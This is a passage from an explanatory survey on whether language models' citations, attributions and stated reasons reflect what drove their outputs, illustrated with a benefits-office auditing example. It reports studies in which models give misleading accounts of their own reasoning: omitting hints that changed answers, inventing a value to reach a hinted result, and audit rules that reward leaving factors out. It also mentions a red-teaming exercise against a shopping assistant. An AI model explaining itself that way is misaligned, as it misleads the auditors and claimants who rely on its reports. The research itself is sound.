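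The control made a much larger difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the raw rates were between 78.9% and 89.6%. Without the planted words, the answer cited these passages in every case, because the researchers had chosen passages that were already cited. The attributable rates were therefore negative, from −10.4 to −21.1 percentage points. Planting the words had changed some answers enough that the passage lost its existing citation.

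Post-rationalization may still have occurred in these cases. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rates were 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. The 80 to 90% figures came from counting citations unrelated to the planted words.

The paper's comparison of search agents with the original Qwen model found no clear change overall. The one exception was an agent called R-Search, whose citations moved 3.0 percentage points more often on RAGTruth. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so smaller improvements remain possible.

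### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used Natural Questions, so their results on that dataset are the best ones to compare. For Qwen, the table counts only citations for the original sentence.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A document it had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
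| A random document or one from another question | 12% | 10.8% |

The two models were about equally likely to cite a document unrelated to the question. Nearly all of the difference between them came from documents that were at least somewhat relevant.

The control doesn't explain this, since Qwen's result for relevant uncited passages is still 14.0% after subtracting the control rate. It also doesn't discredit the 55% for Command R+, because the earlier researchers looked for citations attached to the original phrase. The 80 to 90% figures came from a looser count of Qwen's citations.

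Part of the difference comes from which cases the researchers counted. The earlier study found the old phrase in 63 to 70% of the new answers and seems to have calculated its percentages from those cases alone. For random documents, for example, it reports 116 of 936 cases, although the experiment had 1,344. If cases without the old phrase counted as failures to cite the planted document, the 57% would fall to 36–40%, still much more than 14.0%.

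The later researchers rejected this filter because seeing the phrase again doesn't show that the planted copy had any effect. In their controls, where nothing was planted, the same four words still appeared in 60 to 74% of answers.

The citation format probably matters more. Command R+ could add the altered document to its existing citations, and the earlier study would count this as a success. Qwen could give only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The planted text also differed, because the researchers copied the whole of the short phrase to which Command R+ had attached its citation, but for Qwen they copied four words from a longer sentence.

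The way Command R+ produces citations may also explain why it was more selective about random documents. Following Cohere's template, the model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations, followed by one with them. The first predictions could exclude an unrelated document, while a relevant one would remain and could then be cited just for containing matching words. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied the model, the citation format and the planted text separately.

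### Whether a moved citation was false

In the Joker example, the test can't establish that the model never used the article about Ledger. The two answers came from separate runs with different inputs, so the model may have used the article the first time and the planted words the second time. It may also have used the article both times and changed only its citation. The earlier study acknowledges that its test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

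The later researchers accept that the second citation could count as following instructions. The prompt told Qwen to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the change, the cartoon summary contained some of the answer's words. The researchers have not checked the moved citations by hand to see how often this reading is reasonable. It fits the Joker case poorly, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name the character he plays.

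The rule of one citation per sentence makes the result harder to interpret. A model that draws on two passages can cite only one of them, so the citation can move from the first passage to the second between runs even if the model used the first in both.

A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either. About 86% of Qwen's citations on Natural Questions did not move to the altered passage, but the model may have produced many of those answers from its training and then cited the passage that matched best. The share of citations that are unfaithful could therefore be higher or lower than the share that move.

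Experiments by van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, help to explain how a citation could change while the source of the answer stays the same. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence:

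effect = (patched preference − irrelevant-document preference) / (relevant-document preference − irrelevant-document preference)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after the change, the effect is 0.5, so the copied activity restored half the difference.

Citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing. Replacing the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate process, running in parallel with answering, can determine whether the model cites.

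They could also control this process. Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 false citations. If a developer can add or remove a citation while the answer stays almost the same, the citation alone is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

This doesn't settle what happened in the Joker example. The main experiments used a single document, so they tested whether the model cited it, while the planting test concerns which passage the model cites. They also looked at matches between the document and the question, whereas the planted words came from the answer. Even if a separate process selected the citation, the model may have taken its answer from the cited document.

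The planting tests suggest how citations could go wrong in the benefits office's ordinary work. Suppose a caseworker saves the assistant's first draft in the claimant's file, and the assistant later writes an updated note. The new note may cite the draft instead of the attendance sheet, because the draft contains the words "The claimant missed two appointments". The citation would look correct, since the statement does appear in the draft. But it would lead the auditor to the assistant's own earlier text, and the auditor would still have to find the attendance entries that support the statement.

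### Added text and missing text

Planted text can be easy to trace with attribution scores. ContextCite, for example, almost always ranked a successful hostile instruction first. Deletions may be harder to trace, according to a small test in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026). The test used SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, to score features inside GPT-2 Small, a very small early language model, as it processed sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

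One experiment tested SHAP on 100 pairs of sentences built with known differences. In some pairs, a clause expressing a sentiment was added to a neutral sentence, and in others the only word expressing a sentiment was deleted. The test was whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that the edit had changed than to randomly chosen features. For additions, the result was 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For deletions, it was 0.520 when each sentence was scored separately and 0.509 when scores were averaged over many sentences.

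The deletions did affect the model, since its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect across many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They also found that SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects of changing the features. An auditor who gets similar scores from two attribution tools should therefore not treat the agreement as confirmation.

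This experiment tested internal features in a sentiment task, so its numbers don't apply to highlights on a case file. But input attribution has a simpler problem with missing text, because it can score only what is in the input. Suppose the office cancelled the 18 March appointment by letter, but someone forgot to add the letter to the file. Its absence may be why the assistant counted two missed appointments, but there is no sentence to highlight. The auditor would have to discover the missing letter some other way, then add it and run the model again.

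## Tests of the reasons a model gives for its own output

The benefits record also contains the model's reason for its sentence, that the attendance sheet shows two missed appointments. This reason is generated text, like the draft, so it may not match what influenced the draft. An auditor can check it with a counterfactual test, by changing one factor in the input and seeing whether the output changes and whether the model's explanation had named that factor.

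Suppose the draft continues, "She has shown little engagement with the process," and the model again gives the missed appointments as its reason. The file also mentions that the claimant once filed a complaint against the office, which should have no bearing on this remark. The auditor generates 100 drafts from the original file and 100 from a copy without the complaint. The remark appears in 80 of the drafts from the original file and 45 of those from the copy. When the model explains the remark in drafts from the original file, it always cites the missed appointments and never mentions the complaint.

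The auditor then puts the complaint back and changes both absences to "attended". The remark still appears in 77 drafts, and chance could easily produce the difference from 80. The explanations therefore left out the complaint, which had a large effect, and named the absences, which had little or no effect.

This result describes what the assistant tends to write about this file. It can't show whether the complaint led to the remark in the stored draft, because 45 drafts generated without the complaint also contained the remark. The auditor also had to suspect the complaint before testing it, since a counterfactual test can only reveal the effects of factors that someone thinks to change.

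### Early tests

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first studies to document unfaithful explanations from language models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position in their explanations, and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

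Turpin and colleagues also asked models which of two people fit a description, without giving enough information to decide. They added weak evidence about each person, such as what each was doing, so that a model could justify a biased choice without mentioning race or gender.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to rate the importance of each word, either before or after the classification. On removal tests such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, its ratings did about as well as those from leave-one-out and LIME, but differed greatly from them. ChatGPT's stated confidence was too coarse to show the effect of removing single words. The similar results may therefore mean only that the tests couldn't separate good ratings from bad ones.

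### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the counterfactual test into a score. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

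For each factor, they measure how much changing it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers:

effect = average over the changed versions of Σ P′(y) log [ P′(y) / P(y) ]

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the change. They also calculate how often the explanations name the factor, averaged over the original and changed versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these mention rates. It is 1 if effects and mention rates rise and fall together in exact proportion, and negative if the explanations tend to name the factors that matter least.

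In the benefits example, the two possible "answers" are a draft with the remark about engagement and one without it. Suppose the auditor also changes the claimant's address, and the remark appears in 79 drafts.

| Factor changed | Drafts with the remark, out of 100 | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Attendance | 77 | 0.003 | 0.6 |
| Address | 79 | 0.0003 | 0 |

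The mention rate for attendance is 0.6 if all the explanations for the original file cite it and 20% still do after the change. The correlation is about −0.49, so these explanations would be a poor guide to what affects the remark.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 of the ambiguous questions about people and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o wrote the changed versions, and each model answered every version 50 times. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, a statistical model pooled information across similar factors. The table shows the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

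| Model | Questions about people | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the question was still ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to their refusal to choose,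 probably because of safety training, and the explanations did not reveal this.

In a medical case, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses food and treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it when explaining the answer. Claude cited her refusal of treatment 96% of the time, although that had an effect of only 0.10.

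One weakness of the score is that it measures relative effects, so it can be low for a question on which no factor matters much and the differences are mostly noise. The method can also fail when factors are correlated, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge. In the benefits test, the auditor would therefore have to change every mention of the two absences, including any in letters.

### Reasoning written before the answer

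The models in these tests wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answered. Unlike a reason written afterwards, this text can influence the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought, and some researchers assume this text shows how the model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and 217 were classified as relying on this assumption for their method or for a safety claim.

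A common way to test the assumption is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length is not a sign of completeness.

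Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The 25% and 39% therefore do not represent reasoning models in general. The models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, averaging 53.9% for hints that gave someone's opinion but only 35.5% for "consistency" hints.

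These rates also depend on who or what classifies the cases. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave an opinion, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answer text that a user would normally see. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The difference could also arise because answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a record that keeps only the answer can lose the only passage that mentions the hint.

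A chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of C, and those arguments might then determine the answer. The stated reasoning would be incomplete but not false. Hint tests can also err in the other direction, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

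Some reasoning is clearly misleading, however. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used an invented value of 0.8 to reach 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had found this value by working backwards from the hint.

#### Changing the reasoning itself

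Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, leave the question unchanged and alter the reasoning instead. They insert a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. An output passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- In the original output, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the text gives a specific reason for changing it.
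- The same is true of the output that continues from the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both.

An auditor could run a similar test on the benefits assistant by inserting "The office cancelled the appointment on 18 March, so there was only one absence" into its reasoning. If the model then reasons as though there was only one absence but still writes "The claimant missed two appointments" without explanation, the reasoning did not determine the draft.

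Han and colleagues tested 12 open models on 7,186 items, counting only those where the flawed argument opposed the model's original conclusion. Of the outputs, 49.7% failed. The pass rate was 73% for the best model, Qwen3-32B, and 26% for the worst, Magistral-Small. Pass rates were also lower for writing code (24%) and mathematics (28%) than for legal questions (70%). Most failures were inconsistencies after the flawed argument, such as a correct answer that came after wrong reasoning the model never corrected.

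A model may spot the planted error and silently replace it with the right value, which helps to explain the low scores in mathematics. The correction is good for the user but makes the written reasoning a poor account of how the model got its answer. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction, and regard such reasoning as partly useful because the answer is still right. Accuracy can't replace a faithfulness test here, because Han and colleagues found almost no relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after adjusting for the model and the task.

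The definition may also be too strict. A model that identifies the planted error and returns to its original conclusion fails the last condition, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Many people would consider that a good example of reasoning that guides an answer. The planted arguments came from o3, so the test measures how a model continues from another model's reasoning, which may differ from how it uses its own.

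Training seems to affect the pass rate. In two families of small models, Han and colleagues compared versions trained on worked examples with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers in the right format. With reinforcement learning, the pass rate fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other.

### Reasons requested afterwards

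A reason that the model writes after the draft can be accurate only if the model can recover what affected the draft. Barez and colleagues give an example of a model failing to do this. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

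Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, used planted hints to test the reasons models give when asked. They collected cases where a hint had changed a model's answer and then asked, "What were the reasons behind your choice?" They counted an explanation as faithful only if it mentioned the hint and relied on it to justify the answer. A second model judged the explanations and agreed with human raters about 93% of the time. Most explanations failed, for both open and commercial models. Alon and colleagues also extended the test to questions without answer options, which are closer to a case note than multiple-choice questions are.

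They then used attribution scores to guide the explanation. Their method computes how much each token of the question contributed to the answer, using a technique that traces relevance backwards through the model's layers. While the model writes its explanation, the method adds these scores to the model's attention:

new attention to token i = original attention + α × relevance of token i

In Llama 3.1 8B, they made this change in layers 17 to 19, where the model starts to favour a particular answer. The strength α has to be high enough to have an effect without making the text repetitive. They chose 0.06 for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They report that the method made explanations significantly more faithful across several models, benchmarks and ways of asking, without retraining.

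If the scores miss a factor, the guided explanation that depends on them will probably miss it too. The method also considers only tokens in the question. It excludes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, so it would not direct the explanation towards a sample note there.

Another approach, used in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trains the model to prefer explanations whose attribution scores more closely match those for its decisions. This improved the match without reducing accuracy. With either approach, an auditor should not treat a stored reason and stored attribution scores that agree as two independent pieces of evidence, because the scores helped to produce the reason.

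### Whether the reasons help predict behaviour

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. If a model predicts heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. They argue that planted hints are becoming less useful for testing because newer models are less easily misled by them.

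The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and each question had two possible answers. In most datasets, the cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five models, four of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Given both cases and the tested model's answer to the first, they predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it.

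Without explanations, the predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. With explanations, they were right 70% to 82% of the time. Mayne and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the errors that remained to be fixed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 out of a possible 27.5 percentage points, or about 35%. Across all the models, this proportion ranged from 11% to 37%.

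Part of this improvement came from correcting a weakness in the predictors. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, they made this error 12% to 20% of the time. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points overall, while the others improved by 11 or 12, so a capable human auditor might also gain less than the averages suggest.

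Mayne and colleagues also checked whether any plausible explanation would help as much. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the model's own explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. However, the borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 31.7% with borrowed explanations and 35.9% with their own. Most of the predictive value therefore came from reasons that another model could supply without knowing how the tested model worked.

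Some explanations also fail seriously despite the average gain. In 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models that Mayne and colleagues list, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the predictors may also have been wrong without them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

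The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For some models, explanations of moral choices made the predictions worse.

These findings are compatible with the frequent failures in the hint tests. A hint test counts only cases where an unusual factor changed the answer, and checks whether the model named that factor. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary differences between cases, and tested whether explanations made predictions more accurate on average. In the benefits example, an explanation that cites missed appointments might lead to correct predictions of the notes for most claimants and still leave out the effect of this claimant's complaint.

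Which text does better also depends on the kind of test. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations meant for users (135 words on average) improved predictions more than the full chain of thought did (722 words). In Young's keyword search, however, hints appeared much more often in the reasoning than in the answers. A short explanation may be better at picking out the main factors, while a long chain of thought is more likely to mention any particular factor.

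An auditor can treat the stored reason in the benefits record as a prediction that the sentence about missed appointments would disappear if the attendance sheet showed no missed appointments. With the same model and the full file, the auditor can test this prediction directly. It is less clear how to score such predictions for whole notes. Mayne and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions and describe extending the test to free-form text as an open problem. For a case note, someone would first have to decide which statements in the new draft the explanation should be able to predict.

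## Studies of people who read explanations

An explanation in the benefits record is useful to an auditor only if it helps them judge the draft better. Researchers have tested this by asking people to rate explanations, and by measuring whether people given an explanation recognise wrong output better.

### Judging an explanation by reading it

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 self-described machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants saw news articles, a small model's summary of each, and coloured highlights showing the attribution scores. They compared two versions of the highlights at a time and chose which one seemed to better explain how the model had generated the summary, and which one they preferred.

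Participants favoured highlights based on BERTScore over those based on log-probability. When C-LIME computed the scores, 54.5% thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better, 35.2% chose log-probability, and the rest saw no difference. When asked which they preferred, 62.5% chose BERTScore and 29.5% chose log-probability. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, but their ratings showed no clear difference between C-LIME and the older method PartitionSHAP. But in removal tests on the same model and dataset, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied, and PartitionSHAP did much worse.

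Participants couldn't check faithfulness, because an article, a summary and coloured highlights don't show what the model would have written without a highlighted sentence. They could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the highlights looked like a sensible basis for the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perception. It therefore can't support their suggestion, based partly on the survey, that a service that returns only text may sometimes be as good for explanation as one that returns probabilities.

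Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, directly tested whether readers can tell what influenced a text. They showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier candidates. Participants had to pick the only candidate whose deletion made the model write something different in place of the target. They saw the replacement sentence as a hint.

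Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Neither education nor experience with AI made a clear difference.

Like leave-one-out, however, the test can miss a sentence's role when the same information appears elsewhere. In one question, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gives that distance, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the maths problem gives the distance too. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader who picked the sentence with the distance may have been right about what information the model used. Still, the result shows that people can't predict the effect of a deletion by reading, so an auditor can't check a removal score that way.

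### Catching wrong answers

An auditor may first want to know whether the note is right, whatever caused it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on this with GPT-3.5. In it, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset of claims that people had written to fool others. Each group of 16 saw different evidence. GPT-3.5's explanations supported the correct answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows each group's accuracy on the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and on those it got wrong.

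| What the group saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were less accurate than people who saw no evidence.

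Explanations for both sides reduced this problem but also removed much of the benefit readers got when GPT-3.5 was right. Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly help, although people took the time to read them. With only 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both,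 or neither. The main measure was how often the participant's final answer agreed with Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise for wrong answers was 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance on its own, but other measures moved in the same direction. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants' average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. This is a concern for audits because an auditor would discover the error by asking further questions.

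Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT both right and wrong answers and had it explain why each was correct, so the explanations were post-rationalizations by design. Readers' willingness to accept them is therefore not evidence that an explanation reflects how a system reached its answer.

Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Most of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

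Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Because there were only three such questions and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, something else about those questions could be responsible for the difference. In the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, though, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. If contradictions do make readers doubt wrong answers, software that makes explanations more consistent without making the answers more accurate could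 remove one of the few clues that readers notice.

### Highlighted facts

Highlights might be safer than prose explanations because they point to the input without making an argument. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested this with 63 students, who checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The models had tagged key facts in each question and the places in their answers that used them. One group saw the tags as coloured highlights, while the other saw the same text without them. Each student judged ten answers from a pool in which half were wrong, with at most two minutes for each.

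| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students right when the answer was correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students right when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students faster and more inclined to accept what they read. Results varied widely between students, so the 5.7-point gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is much less likely to be.

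Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Whether that is a benefit depends on which mistakes matter. Suppose a benefits office reviews 100 notes, ten of them wrong, and its reviewers perform like these students. Without highlights, they would reject about 19 good notes and accept about 3 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject about 14 good notes and accept 4 or 5 wrong ones. They would make fewer mistakes in total, but more claimants would have a wrong note on file. If more than about a quarter of the notes were wrong, as might happen among disputed cases, highlights would also increase the total number of mistakes.

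The models placed these highlights themselves, so the highlights are closer to self-explanations than to attribution scores. Readers see coloured text in either case, but the experiment doesn't show whether highlights from a removal method would mislead people as much. Those highlights might even help if they pointed to an entry the model had misread.

### Auditors who work from AI drafts

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied people doing an audit, most of them beginners. In February 2026, 71 students tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for example by getting it to give unsafe advice. They worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. Half of the students used the agents first.

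With the agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the auditors judged success themselves after seeing the agents' assessments, and no independent expert checked the conversations. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in the auditors' judgement rather than better attacks.

The auditors rarely departed from what the agents had written. The agent that detected failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges. For those 275, the auditor's category of failure matched the agent's in 264 cases, and the severity rating matched in 222. Auditors submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity with the agents and 14% without them.

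An auditor may have agreed with the agent because they didn't check its answer or because the agent was right. These explanations are hard to separate because the auditors did not record their own view before seeing the agent's. Their comments suggest that both happened. Some said the agent had caught failures they would have missed, and others said it flagged harmless conversations. One wrote of the assisted session, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

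The reports were also longer with the agents, at a median of 52 words compared with 16 without, and much of the extra text came from the drafts. A later reader could easily take the length as a sign of careful work.

Park and colleagues then showed the students' records to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online commerce. The practitioners looked for the conversations behind the totals, and asked who had taken part and whether a failure came from the model or from a missing content filter. They also wanted to know whether the auditing agents were up to date and reliable. One wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. The practitioners treated findings as something to verify, but the interviews covered only what they said they would need, and did not test whether they would catch a wrong finding in a well-written report.

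### From lay readers to auditors

An auditor at the benefits office has advantages that most of these participants lacked. The crowdworkers judged trivia on subjects they knew little about, while the auditor has the claimant's file and perhaps years of experience with similar cases. A dispute also gives the auditor a reason to doubt the note before reading any explanation. The error rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often auditors would err.

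More time may not be enough, though. Si and colleagues set no time limit, and their participants still did badly with wrong explanations. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people could question ChatGPT about each problem for as long as they wished, and they accepted 9 of its 13 wrong first answers. Records help only if the auditor opens them and trusts them over the explanation. Technical expertise is no guarantee either. The practitioners in the MExGen survey had plenty of it but could still judge only how the highlights looked.

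An auditor who has to sign a finding and defend it on appeal has more reason to check the stored explanation than a student in a 12-minute exercise, but having to clear 60 records by Friday is a reason to accept it without checking. None of the experiments varied responsibility or workload in this way.

Most of these studies also had people judge whether an answer was true, not what had caused it. Only Levy and colleagues tested people's judgements of cause against measured effects.

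None of these studies compared auditors who had stored attribution scores with auditors who had only the draft and the file, so it is unknown whether such scores would help the benefits auditor. An office could test this by planting known errors in case notes, giving the scores to half of its reviewers, and counting how many errors each group finds and how often it identifies the right cause.

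## How the choice of checks changes what a model reports

Testing every sentence in a 98-sentence file three times would take 294 runs, so an auditor with a limited budget might test only the factors that the model says were important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that testing only those factors can reward a model for leaving factors out.

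The tests of stated reasons described earlier did not reward models for faithful explanations. Rewards matter when a developer trains a model on audit scores or a prompt tells the model to maximise them. An office could accidentally have a similar effect by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose explanations passed the most checks.

### The verification game

Zhang and colleagues describe a game between a verifier and a model. The verifier divides the input into factors, such as paragraphs or numbers, and announces how it will choose factors to check and how it will score the results. The model answers a question and then reports an importance pⱼ between 0 and 1 for each factor j.

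To check a factor, the verifier replaces it n times and records the share of tests in which the answer changes, D̂ⱼ. The factor's true influence, Δⱼ, is the probability that a replacement changes the answer. Each checked factor gets the score

−(pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)²

This is a version of the Brier score, which was developed for weather forecasts. The best possible score is 0, and factors that the verifier doesn't check also count as 0. On average, a checked factor scores

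−(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² − Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n

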